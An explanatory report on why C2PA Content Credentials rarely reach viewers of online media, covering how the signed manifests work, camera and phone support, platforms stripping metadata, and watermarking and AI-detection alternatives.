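# The Verge's reporting on why C2PA Content Credentials rarely reach users

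## What Content Credentials are, and what The Verge reported

Content Credentials are signed records stored with an image, video or audio file. They show where the file came from, which tools made or changed it, and when. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta, sets the standard for writing and reading them, which is also called C2PA. In August 2024 Jess Weatherbed, who covers creative software for the technology news site The Verge, asked in *This system can sort real pictures from AI fakes* why people weren't seeing this information when a file can already hold everything needed to authenticate a picture. People looking at news photographs on X or Reddit saw no trace of it, and she found little change when she returned to the subject in 2025 and 2026.

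### Making and checking a credential

The basic unit of the standard is the manifest, a block of data that a camera or program usually writes into the file itself. It consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, such as that a certain camera created it or that a generative AI model produced it. The claim links the assertions together, and the signature makes later changes to the claim detectable. Two assertions are required. One lists the actions performed on the file, and the other, the "hard binding", ties the manifest to that particular file.

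The binding works through a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the picture's data. Changing a single pixel changes the number, and finding a second picture with the same number is practically impossible. The tool stores the hash as an assertion, puts the hashes of its assertions into the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. The signature comes with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to, for example, a certain maker's camera. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm a site's identity.

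To check a credential, the reader's software recomputes H(P) and the hashes of the assertions and compares them with the stored values. It then uses the public key to test whether S is a signature on C, and looks up whether the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. A hash mismatch means that the picture or its record changed after signing. A failure at the trust list is less serious, because the signature may still be valid even though no authority approved by C2PA vouches for the signer. Certificates also expire, so a tool can add a time-stamp from a trusted service to show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

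Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture at a rally with a C2PA-enabled camera. The camera writes and signs a first manifest, which contains details of the camera, a thumbnail and the hash H(P₁) of the picture data P₁. At the newspaper, the picture desk crops the photo and darkens its corners, the two edits in an example from C2PA's implementation guidance. H(P₁) doesn't match the edited data P₂, so the camera's manifest alone would fail the check. A C2PA-aware editing program therefore checks the first manifest when it opens the photo and writes a second one on export. The second manifest contains an "opened" action that points to the original as its parent, actions for the crop and the darkened corners, the new hash H(P₂), and a signature made with the editing program's key. The file that leaves the newspaper contains both manifests.

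A reader's software can fully check the second manifest, but it can't check the camera's hash in the same way because P₁ is gone. It has to rely on the editing program's record that the first manifest was valid when the photo arrived. C2PA acknowledges this in its explainer, and also that the edit history can have gaps. If someone crops the photo in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, the next signature implicitly covers the crop even though no manifest records it.

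A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this exact file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. The key normally belongs to a camera or a program, and identifying the photographer or publisher requires an optional extension to the core standard. A valid credential also doesn't show that the scene is true, because a credentialed camera can produce a validly signed photograph of a staged event or of a good print of a fake. C2PA says in its documents that it makes no judgment on whether the recorded provenance is true. The check covers only whether the record is well formed, untampered with and signed by someone on the trust list.

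A missing credential proves even less. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, then tells readers to assume nothing from the absence, because adding a credential is optional. Guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Australian, Canadian and British agencies (2025) says more firmly that absence should not automatically lower trust, because people leave provenance out for privacy or because their tools cannot record it. The agencies also warn that once credentials are common, the public may come to suspect files without them anyway. Credentials still seem far from common, and as long as most files lack them, the system helps viewers only when a credential is present and visible to them.

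### Who joined, and what they promised

Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* announced the CAI on 4 November 2019, in collaboration with The New York Times Company and Twitter. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-authentication company Truepic founded C2PA on 22 February 2021 to unify the CAI's work with a similar project led by Microsoft and the BBC. Andy Parsons explained for the CAI in *Twitter joins the C2PA steering committee* that C2PA would then write the specification, while the CAI turned to education, advocacy and prototypes.

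C2PA released the first full version of the standard in January 2022. The companies most relevant to The Verge's question joined C2PA's steering committee later. According to C2PA's news archive, Google joined in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. TikTok, previously an ordinary member, joined the committee in July 2026.

Twitter's place in all this needs settling, because The Verge has given two versions. In October 2025 Weatherbed called it a founding member of the CAI; in February 2026 she called it a founder of C2PA. It belonged to both bodies but helped to launch only the CAI. C2PA (2021) announced on 13 May of that year that Twitter was joining its steering committee, almost three months after the founding, and named the six founders without it. Twitter was still on the committee in March 2022, according to C2PA's *Industry Leaders Advancing Digital Media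 Transparency and Global Adoption of Content Provenance* (2022), and had dropped off the list that C2PA (2023) gave in June of the next year. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so Weatherbed's account that it withdrew after the purchase fits. (The 2023 list may be incomplete, since it leaves out Arm as well, so it is weak evidence for the date.)

By then the platforms had not yet made the promises people now judge them by. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, later collected three. In February 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that it was important to help people know when photorealistic content was made with AI. In May Patrick Corrigan, LinkedIn's vice president for digital safety, committed the company to letting everyone accurately identify AI-generated images and video. LinkedIn was also going to display credentials prominently,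 according to Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI*, a September 2024 roundup of the standard's progress.

Google's pledge came that same month and is the most specific. Laurie Richardson (2024), in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, promised that people could use the "About this image" feature in Google Search to learn whether a picture with C2PA data came from AI tools. Google's advertising systems would also use the data to help enforce its policies, but viewers would not see this. On YouTube, the company was only "exploring" ways to pass on information, and only for footage from a camera. Richardson did not promise that Google would use credentials to label every AI video. Meta and LinkedIn made broader promises that are harder to keep. Their promises are also about identifying AI content, whereas the standard records the history of any file, including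 real photographs.

### Weatherbed's verdict and how she reached it

In the article of 21 August 2024, Weatherbed attributed the problem to interoperability. She argued that too few cameras, editing programs and platforms supported the standard, and that getting the rest to adopt it was taking years. She interviewed Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic and Parsons, who by then sat on C2PA's steering committee as well as running Adobe's content authenticity work. Apple and Google did not answer her questions about phones, Meta would not disclose whether it planned to extend its labels, and the maker of the photo editor Capture One said it was "looking into" the standard. She concluded that the initiative might be doomed unless everyone took part, but that cryptographic labeling was still probably the best approach available.

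The second main article, *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* (27 October 2025), followed OpenAI's release of Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. OpenAI was on C2PA's steering committee and attached Content Credentials to every Sora 2 clip, as the standard intends. Weatherbed reported that none of the clips she had seen reposted to X, Instagram or TikTok had a label identifying them as AI-generated. She had never come across an AI label while browsing TikTok or YouTube. She concluded that the "honor system" on which C2PA relied was not working.

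Neither article gives any counts. The evidence is interviews, replies from companies (some didn't respond), one reporter's feeds, and a viral TikTok clip that the detection company Copyleaks pointed out. This is better evidence than it may seem that ordinary people rarely notice credentials, because Weatherbed had covered the CAI for three years and still took weeks to realize that Sora's videos had them. But it can't establish a rate, because nobody can tell how many AI videos she scrolled past or whether her feeds were typical. One of her main outside sources, Ben Colman, also has a commercial interest. He runs Reality Defender, which makes software that estimates whether a file is AI-generated, and he told her that C2PA needed to work alongside other tools. He may well be right, and his company is itself a C2PA member, but one would expect him to hold that view given what he sells.

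On 5 February 2026, in the episode *Reality is losing the deepfake war* of The Verge's podcast Decoder, host Nilay Patel asked Weatherbed whether the project had already failed. "I would say this has failed," she answered, and she later called the hope of a universal solution "dead in the water". She still thought credentials could help on some platforms if companies stopped removing the data and found a way to explain it. Her 23 February article, *If Big Tech cared about fighting AI slop, we wouldn't be drowning in it* (2026), called C2PA a "glorified honor system" that was never likely to succeed as an ultimate answer to deepfakes.

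Her position hardened over those eighteen months. In 2024 she described an unfinished rollout that more members and more time might fix. In 2026 she said the rollout could never be complete enough, because it needs everyone who makes or hosts media to take part, including the makers of tools built for abuse. More labels would therefore address her 2024 criticism but not the later one.

### Was C2PA ever meant to do this?

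The main objection to her verdict is that she faults C2PA for failing at a job it was not built to do. A standard for recording a file's history will not catch a fake from a tool that writes no record, and C2PA's explainer says that credentials are no cure-all for misinformation. Parsons told Weatherbed for the 23 February article, "This is not a silver bullet," but added that it does solve a whole class of problems. Google's 2024 pledge also came with a warning that no silver bullet exists.

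Weatherbed agrees with most of this. On Decoder, she credited Adobe with a system that helps creative people prove that they made something and how they made it, a use she sees every day. But she said other companies then joined and presented the system as an AI safeguard that made it acceptable to release the next generator. She faults the system for not doing what the public was told to expect from it.

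This objection has some merit, and it does not apply only to the latecomers. Adobe opened its September 2024 roundup with viral deepfakes and the coming US election, declared "Fortunately, there is a solution!", and conceded near the end that credentials are only part of one. Weatherbed may even concede too much. She said on Decoder that C2PA was never designed to work on this scale, but when Twitter joined in 2021, the coalition said in a press release that it aimed for a standard that could be deployed "at social media scale". Its current explainer describes a workflow in which the manifest travels with the file through social media and is shown to the viewer as a clear badge or icon. C2PA was designed to show people the credentials that exist, not to catch every fake, so the objection answers the broad charge but not her original question.

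A viewer sees a credential only if three steps succeed. The first is attachment, in which a camera, editing program or AI generator writes the credential into the file. The second is survival, in which the credential stays intact through every edit, copy and upload on the way to the platform. The third is display, in which the platform reads the credential and shows something on the screen that a person will notice. If a step fails, a reporter browsing TikTok sees an unlabeled video and can't tell which step it was.

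## Which cameras, editing programs and AI generators attach credentials

More products can attach credentials than in 2024, but much of the growth is in professional cameras, the newest phones and paid add-ons.

### Cameras

In August 2024 The Verge found that only a few cameras supported the C2PA standard. Leica had built it into a new model, the M11-P, and Sony had added it to the Alpha 1, Alpha 7S III and Alpha 7 IV through firmware updates. Nikon and Canon had pledged to adopt the standard but had mostly not done so.

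New camera models that attach credentials spread slowly because photographers keep their cameras for years, Weatherbed said on Decoder. She loosely put the chance that an established model could be updated to attach them at "50/50". Leica was the only camera maker she had approached that would talk to her, and its answers were vague.

Leica had been more forthcoming about why it launched the SL3 without credentials only months after the M11-P. In PetaPixel's *Why Leica’s SL3 Doesn’t Support Content Authenticity* (2024), a spokesperson said that firmware could add C2PA support but would not meet Leica's standard for encrypting the data. The M11-P has a dedicated chip for its private keys, which older Leicas lack. Nico Köhler, the company's head of product experience, told The Phoblographer that Leica's phone app could add credentials instead, but that sending private keys through it could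 compromise security. The concern is reasonable, since anyone who extracts a camera's key can sign whatever they like in its name. Still, Sony's updates show that Leica held back because of the risk rather than a technical barrier. Leica has since added credentials to the SL3-S, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Content Credentials arrives in the SL3-S camera, Leica’s most versatile full-frame system*.

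Sony now charges $24.99 a year for the licence that lets a supported camera sign still pictures, but not video, according to its product page *Camera Authenticity Solution*, current to December 2026. Andy Stout reported in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now also use Camera Verify, a Sony checking service first limited to selected news agencies. The photographer uploads a signed picture and gets a report to share as a link. The link works even if a platform doesn't keep or show the credential, but viewers have to click it.

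Canon joined C2PA in 2023 and began rolling out its credentials system in May 2026. According to Canon (2026), the system is for news organisations, works with the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, requires paid activation and began in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Reuters tested the cameras before launch. Basile Simon writes in *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* that an earlier trial by Reuters, Canon and the Starling Lab needed modified prototypes. A photo desk can benefit from such a system even if readers never see a credential, so Canon's launch may do more for newsrooms than for the people Weatherbed was writing about.

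PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reports that Fujifilm began adding support in 2024 and Panasonic joined C2PA in 2025. Its writer asked every camera manufacturer why progress was so slow. Many were waiting for news publications to use the system, while the publications were waiting for more cameras to support it.

### How Nikon came to revoke its certificates

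Nikon says it was the first camera maker to join both C2PA and the CAI, in 2021. It released its first product with credentials four years later, through new firmware for the Z6III on 27 August 2025. Nikon confirmed a flaw eight days later and soon suspended its credentials service.

The photographer Adam Horshack had found the problem in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he first got a valid signature on a picture from a camera with no certificate. He then generated an AI image of a pug flying a plane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format, grafted it onto a file from his uncertified Z6III, and used the multiple-exposure mode to get his certified camera to sign the result. A dedicated key chip like Leica's might not have stopped him, because he didn't steal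 the key and the camera itself signed a picture it should have rejected.

Nikon told users that it would revoke every certificate issued before the suspension. This was the right remedy, but it depended on other people's verification tools, which didn't check for revoked certificates by default, so Horshack's pictures kept passing. When he forced the check, the pictures failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source verification tool, to change the default. In the meantime, owners could still sign new pictures if they avoided synchronizing their cameras with Nikon's cloud.

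Nikon's credential service was still off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), from October, lists neither a repair nor a relaunch. Nikon therefore appears to have gone more than a year without working credentials. The Verge complained about missing information, but for a few weeks Nikon's customers had a worse problem because their software could confirm a false record.

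### Phones

Phones matter more than dedicated cameras here because far more people take pictures with them. In 2025 Google added C2PA support to the Pixel 10, as Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*. Every picture from the phone's camera app gets a credential, according to Wikipedia's *Content Credentials*, and Google Photos adds a list of later edits, whether or not they used AI. The signature shows that a Pixel 10 took the picture, but not which one. Google built the feature for its own phones, not for Android as a whole, so other makers' phones don't get it automatically.

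Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attach a credential only when someone edits a picture with AI. PetaPixel called this backward because C2PA was originally pitched as a way to prove that photos were real. Samsung's choice makes more sense if the aim is to label AI content, as the platforms had promised to do. But it leaves an ordinary Galaxy photo with no credential, just like an AI fake whose credential someone has removed.

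Apple did not join C2PA. Weatherbed said on Decoder that sources had told her Apple had discussed joining, but that nothing public had come of the talks. She suspected that Apple didn't want to back a system it knew to be flawed. She may have been right, since in September 2026 Apple (2026) published the design of its own system, Reference Image, along with a list of faults in the C2PA approach.

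Reference Image is an optional mode on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. In this mode, the phone restarts its image sensor in a special state where the sensor signs the raw pixel values immediately after capture and its firmware can't alter them. Each sensor generates its own private key on the factory line and never releases it, as Sam Gregory (2026) explained in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. A separate security chip signs details from elsewhere in the phone, such as the zoom setting. Apple calls the signed bundle a secure digital negative.

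Raw pixel values need processing to become a viewable picture. If the photographer chooses to "develop" the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says process data without letting anyone, including Apple, see it. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and phone belong together, do the minimum processing needed and sign the finished image. All Reference Images have the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two came from the same phone. The photographer keeps a normal photo to edit and a reference version that still shows whatever the edits removed.

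The system also sets an earliest and a latest possible time of capture. The phone fetches a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels, so the signature can't be older than the token. After the capture, the phone gets a second token, which shows that the picture already existed by then. If the tokens are from 14:00 and 14:16, the photographer can prove only that the picture was taken between those times. Resetting the phone's clock doesn't change either limit. Canon's cameras take the capture time from an internal clock, which Canon doesn't guarantee to be exact.

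Apple criticizes the security of other systems because they sign a picture only after the device's software has processed it. An attacker who feeds false pixels into the connection from the sensor, or takes over the operating system, can get a fake signed. Viewers also don't notice a failure anywhere in the later chain of edits. Nikon's signed pug picture supports the general worry about what happens before signing. But Apple avoids the problem of editing chains partly by certifying only the unedited picture, and newspapers crop and adjust nearly everything.

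Apple also criticizes C2PA because it can tie a picture to a particular device or person, which could endanger photographers. Some products do this, but the standard doesn't require it. Naming the photographer is optional, and the Pixel 10's signature doesn't identify the phone.

Gregory works for the human rights group WITNESS, which spent years arguing for something like Reference Image, and he contributed to C2PA's guidance on possible harms. Apple briefed him before the launch. He called Reference Image the most reliable method yet for showing that a photo depicts reality, and he praised Apple for separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity. But he noted that Apple's paper doesn't say whether its fraud checks look for someone photographing a screen. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised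 the same objection and pointed out that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

The screen objection is the more serious one, because a sensor can correctly sign the light from a very good monitor. Better signing doesn't solve this, although Sony tries to detect photographed screens by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional. For now, Reference Image will rarely reach anyone's feed, because it works on two new phones, the photographer has to choose it in advance, and viewers from other companies have been promised but not released.

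### Privacy as a reason to leave credentials out

Some files lack credentials because their creators had good reason not to attach them. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 report from the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, found that credentials can include precise locations and details about creators, and can connect to commercial or government identity systems. Tools can redact only some of this information. C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that redacted information may remain accessible in some cases and that governments could misuse the system.

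Even routine edits can leave identifying details. In *C2PA Investigations*, a 2025 talk by software developer and photographer Tim Bray, the sample data from one Lightroom edit includes the camera's serial number and exposure setting. Someone with two such files could link them to the same camera. News photographers sent to hostile places deliberately get cameras without C2PA for this kind of reason, according to Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact*.

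Adding credentials is supposed to be voluntary, but people are less free to opt out if viewers distrust files without them. Goldman also reported concerns that independent journalists and small outlets could struggle to get onto trust lists and see their work discounted. Weatherbed later argued that the system needs everyone to take part. Pixel phones and Reference Image suggest that photographers can sign images without exposing their identity, but until most tools work that way, universal participation would put some people at risk.

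### Editing programs

An editing program can add to a camera's credentials or create them for a photo that has none. Adobe announced support in Photoshop in 2021, and The Verge found in 2024 that both Photoshop and Lightroom could write credentials automatically, including a note of any generative AI use. Sources disagree on whether users must turn the feature on. Weatherbed wrote in October 2025 that Photoshop applies credentials automatically, while Wikipedia describes a feature that users can enable and Goldman called Adobe's approach generally opt-in. If it is mostly opt-in, we can infer little from Photoshop's popularity about how many edited pictures have credentials.

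The Verge found no support for Content Credentials in Affinity Photo or GIMP in August 2024, although some of their users wanted it. Editing a signed photo in even one program without that support can break the provenance record that began in the camera.

A record that begins in an editing program also can't establish where the picture came from. Photoshop can correctly record that someone opened a file and brightened it, but the entry will look the same whether a camera or an AI model made the original. On Decoder, Patel suggested that photo agencies could instead vouch for pictures from trusted photographers with older cameras. Weatherbed thought this would probably be the best use of the system at present, but said nobody had set this up. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada do something similar on a smaller scale by attaching credentials to media they produce or verify.

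### AI generators

Credentials should be easiest to attach to AI-generated files, because the company that runs a generator controls every file leaving its servers. OpenAI attaches them to Sora videos, though Weatherbed took weeks to notice the credentials. In December 2025, OpenAI told WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* that downloaded Sora videos included both C2PA data and a visible watermark. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, said on the same programme that customers who paid for access through OpenAI's programming interface got no visible mark. Sora's files still carried credentials, so the missing labels in Weatherbed's feeds suggest a failure after attachment.

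Meta's record is worse. For its 2026 audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to the output of meta.ai. Google had become more consistent since the first audit the previous October. Meta may mark its files in other ways, but a platform that looks only for C2PA data wouldn't detect those marks. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, so this strongly supports Weatherbed's "honor system" charge, since even committee members evidently don't have to sign their own output.

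Some AI videos would lack credentials even if every C2PA member complied fully. Suppose, for illustration, that members' tools produce 70 of every 100 AI videos. If members sign all of them and platforms preserve and display every credential, viewers still see labels on at most 70. Recruiting more companies raises that number, but anyone running an open-source generator on their own computer can remove the code that writes credentials. In an October 2025 clip replayed by WBUR, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that there would be many fake videos "generated with no watermark by some open source model". People who intend to deceive will prefer such tools, so credentials are probably least common on the most harmful fakes.

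One way around this is to sign real photos and treat everything unsigned as suspect, as PetaPixel wanted. But that would require nearly every camera and phone to sign photos, which is a long way off. Sean Goedecke makes the general point in his title, *C2PA only works if everything is signed*. This seems right for spotting fakes, but it is too strong for a newspaper that wants to prove where its own photograph came from, because a valid credential on that photograph is useful whether or not others sign theirs.

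The dates below show how recent the evidence for each company is.

| Company | Role in C2PA | What it attaches | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | Uses the standard | Credentials on the M11-P and SL3-S | 2025 |
| Sony | Steering committee, co-chair | Credentials on stills from supported cameras, with a paid licence | December 2026 |
| Canon | Member since 2023 | Credentials on two models for news organisations, with paid activation | May 2026 |
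| Nikon | Member since 2021 | Nothing while its service is suspended | August 2026 |
| Google | Steering committee | Credentials on Pixel 10 photos; more consistent credentials on AI output | September 2025 (phone), 2026 (AI) |
| Samsung | Uses the standard | Credentials on AI-edited pictures only (Galaxy S25) | June 2025 |
| Apple | Had not joined by February 2026 | Its own Reference Image signature, on request | September 2026 |
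| Adobe | Founding member | Credentials from Photoshop and Lightroom | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Steering committee | Credentials on downloaded Sora videos | December 2025 |
| Meta | Steering committee | Apparently no credentials on meta.ai output | 2026 |

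## How credentials are lost when files are shared

Platforms rarely publish the exact file a user uploads. They make smaller, more compressed copies that load quickly on phones. Each copy is a new file, so it contains the original's manifest only if the platform's software carries it over.

Even a platform that wants to keep the credential can't just copy it to the resized photo. Shrinking the rally photo changes its hash, as cropping did at the newspaper, so the old manifest would make a genuine photo look tampered with. The platform has to sign a new manifest that records the change, as the picture desk did. C2PA says credentials are commonly lost because platforms publish altered copies without such a manifest.

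A screenshot of an image does not keep the image's Content Credentials. The phone or computer saves what is on the screen as a new picture without opening the original file, so it has no manifest to copy.

Weatherbed noted in *OpenAI says it’s getting serious about AI detection and labeling* (2026) that some platforms accidentally remove the data during upload. Platforms also have a decent reason to strip metadata in general, because doing so protects users' privacy. Bray said that professional publishing software routinely strips the data, and that he struggled to find a credentialed photo made entirely with off-the-shelf products. On his page, the small version of that photo has no credentials, but the larger version behind it does.

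### What OpenAI and Adobe admitted

In May 2026, Weatherbed's *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems* quoted OpenAI's statement on its help page that "most social media platforms today remove metadata from uploaded images", and that a screenshot could also remove it. *OpenAI adds C2PA metadata and signature to DALL-E 3 AI-generated images* reproduces the same wording from February 2024, when OpenAI began adding credentials to pictures from its DALL·E 3 generator. OpenAI therefore knew about the problem before it joined C2PA's steering committee, and long before it released Sora 2.

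Weatherbed's October 2025 article relied on a similar admission by John Collomosse, a research scientist at Adobe. In his 2024 post for the Content Authenticity Initiative, *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, he wrote that platforms still commonly removed metadata even though LinkedIn and TikTok had adopted Content Credentials. Collomosse had a reason to stress the problem because he was also promoting Adobe's watermark as the remedy, but tests support his claim.

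For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a Sora clip, confirmed that it had credentials and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials. The test used only one clip, but the result is probably typical because upload software presumably treats most clips alike. The reporters lost the metadata without removing it themselves, so there is no need to guess, as Weatherbed did that same month, that people who posted unlabeled AI videos had "likely removed the metadata".

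A year later, in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that the platforms still commonly stripped provenance signals. On its help page, OpenAI now says only that platforms can "sometimes" remove metadata, which seems to understate the problem.

### Deleted, not passed on, or not shown

The Verge's reporting sometimes does not distinguish between different reasons why a viewer sees no credential. A platform may delete the credential without using it, read it but publish a copy of the file without it, or leave it in the published file but not display it.

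In August 2024 The Verge reported that X didn't display C2PA data. Digimarc, which sells watermarks, wrote in *C2PA 2.1* (2024) that X was deleting it. In the Post's test, YouTube removed the credential from the video but seems to have read it first, because it added "Altered or synthetic content" to the clip's description. Parsons told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. The larger photo on Bray's page still has its credential, but readers can't tell without special software.

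If the credential is still in the file, a viewer can save the file and upload it to a checking site, or install a browser extension that flags the credential. Once the credential is deleted, those tools find nothing, as with a file that never had one. A platform that reads the credential, shows a label and then publishes a stripped copy therefore helps only its own viewers, because anyone who downloads that copy and posts it elsewhere is posting a file with no credential.

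### Can a credential survive a screenshot?

Weatherbed seems to have contradicted herself about screenshots. In August 2024 she wrote that there was "currently no solution" to them. In October 2025 she wrote that embedded metadata could help artists get credit even after someone screenshotted and reposted their work. Taken literally, the later statement is wrong, because embedded metadata doesn't survive a screenshot. But software can sometimes use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint to find a stored copy of the metadata.

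Parsons explained how in *Durable Content Credentials*, a 2024 post from the Content Authenticity Initiative. Before the rally photo leaves the newspaper, the editing program hides a watermark in the pixels. A watermark can hold very little data, so it contains only a short identifier and a pointer to the manifest. The program also computes a fingerprint, a short description of how the picture looks. Resizing a picture changes its hash completely but should barely change its fingerprint. The program adds the identifier and the fingerprint to the manifest, signs it, puts one copy in the file and sends another to an online database.

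Suppose a reader finds a screenshot of the photo on X. Their software decodes the watermark, looks up the identifier in the database and retrieves the manifest. It then compares the screenshot's fingerprint with the stored one, which should catch anyone who has copied the newspaper's watermark onto a different picture, and checks the manifest's signature. If both checks pass, the reader can see the newspaper's record, including the camera details, the crop and the darkened corners.

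That record describes the newspaper's file, though, and its hash won't match the screenshot. The reader learns only that the screenshot closely resembles a picture the newspaper signed. A fingerprint loose enough to match a resized picture may also match one in which someone has changed a word on a placard. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that checking sites show thumbnails of the source pictures where possible, which would help a reader spot the difference.

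Without a watermark, software can still search by fingerprint, but false matches become a serious problem. Suppose two unrelated pictures have matching fingerprints once in a million comparisons. A search through a billion records would turn up about a thousand false matches. A watermark leads to a single record, so the software makes one comparison and the chance of a false match stays at one in a million. C2PA recommends that a person review anything found by fingerprint.

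Young and colleagues go further, saying that fingerprints can help investigators but can't support high-confidence results. A watermark can support such results if it leads to a securely signed manifest. The team modeled 60 combinations of credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, and only 20 gave high confidence, according to The Decoder.

Somebody also has to maintain the database for recovery to work, and somebody else has to build the lookup into software that people use. C2PA doesn't run a central database. It publishes a list of watermarking and fingerprinting methods and a standard way to query the services behind them, but in September 2025 its members were still discussing how software should find the right service. If the newspaper never stored the manifest, or the database has closed, the search finds nothing. Heavy cropping can damage the watermark so that the software can't read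 it or reads the wrong identifier. Some photographers will refuse to store anything online, and Parsons gave the example of a photojournalist whose main concern is privacy.

Weatherbed's 2024 statement was therefore too strong, since the standard already allowed for this kind of recovery and Digimarc announced a working version six days later. But Digimarc's version required its own browser extension and a picture that carried its watermark, so she was right in practice for nearly everyone looking at a screenshot in 2024.

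### SynthID and Content Seal

A watermark can also be useful without a stored manifest. Google's SynthID marks media as the output of an AI tool, and a detector looks for the mark itself. OpenAI said on 19 May 2026, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, that it would add SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface, and keep attaching Content Credentials. It added SynthID to audio in July. The credential provides more detail, but the watermark is more likely to survive copying. A SynthID match on a screenshot can show that OpenAI's tools produced the image, but not what anyone did to it afterwards.

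OpenAI also released a checking tool that looks for both signals. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive. The tool handles images and audio but not video, according to the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters. So it can't directly check the Sora videos that prompted Weatherbed's October 2025 article, although some journalists try it on screenshots of them.

The published tests of SynthID are small but encouraging. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *Good news on the AI slop front. No, really!*, describe a test in which Google's Gemini chatbot recognized all ten lightly edited screenshots of Google AI images. Gemini failed on another image after a student cropped it heavily and distorted its pixels. Ten successes are weak evidence, because a detector that misses a quarter of such images would still recognize all ten about one time in 18. The EBU also saw SynthID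 miss a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. Still, PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* reported that organizers of a photography competition disqualified its winner after finding a SynthID mark.

Meta instead built its own watermark, Content Seal, which it launched in July 2026 with its image generator Muse Image. Four months earlier, its Oversight Board had urged it to use its own tools against deceptive AI content. Content Seal is proprietary and works with neither SynthID nor Content Credentials, according to Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*. Engadget's reporter found that Meta's detector recognized screenshots of new Muse images but not pictures from Meta's older models. The reporter also soon hit a daily limit on checks.

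Reuters then tested the detector on 40 Muse images. It identified all 40 originals but missed 22 of them (55%) once Reuters had cropped the images to roughly a third or a half of their size, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. But Meta had also told users that a negative result meant an image was "unlikely" to have come from its AI. Reuters' result makes that advice unsafe for cropped pictures, and OpenAI's refusal to draw a conclusion is the better policy.

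The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* said Content Seal sounded like "a less accessible and reliable version of SynthID" and argued that Meta should have used Google's system. The daily limit supports the complaint about access. The claim about reliability is harder to judge because none of the testers put both watermarks through the same edits. Reuters cropped its images far more heavily than Silverman and Mantzarlis edited their ten screenshots, and SynthID also failed on a heavily cropped image.

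### What statistical detectors can add

Statistical detectors look for traces that AI generators tend to leave in pictures or video, so they don't need a credential or a watermark. Of these methods, only statistical detectors can provide any evidence about a fake from an open-source generator that adds no marks. Reality Defender sells one, and in summer 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia introduced another for newsrooms and content moderators. Nvidia's detector scores each frame of a video and then the whole video. The EBU got mixed results from its demo.

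Unlike a valid signature, these detectors give a probability, and even modest error rates can make many of their warnings wrong when most pictures are real. In a feed where 100 of every 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, a detector that is right 95% of the time for both real and AI pictures would correctly flag 95 AI pictures but also flag 45 of the 900 real ones, so about a third of its warnings would be wrong.

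| Method | What it can establish | What survives copying | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached credential | Who signed the file and the history they recorded | Nothing after a screenshot or an upload that strips metadata | Anyone with C2PA software |
| Invisible watermark | Which company's tools made or edited the content, or which stored manifest belongs to it | Often the mark after light edits, less often after heavy cropping | Anyone with access to that watermark's detector |
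| Statistical AI detector | How likely it is that AI made the content | Some of the traces, depending on the edits | Anyone with access to the detector, even if the file has no mark |

### Why several private watermarks bring back the old problem

In 2024 Ibrahim of Truepic told The Verge that watermarking could be robust but wasn't interoperable. OpenAI's adoption of Google's SynthID partly addresses that problem. Google says more than 180 billion pieces of content now have the mark, and it opened its detector to the public in October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). But Meta has its own system, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner ByteDance has a detector for its own tools. The French AI company Mistral announced its own watermark and checking page, alongside C2PA metadata, in *Content authenticity and detection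 tools for generative AI transparency* on 2 December 2026.

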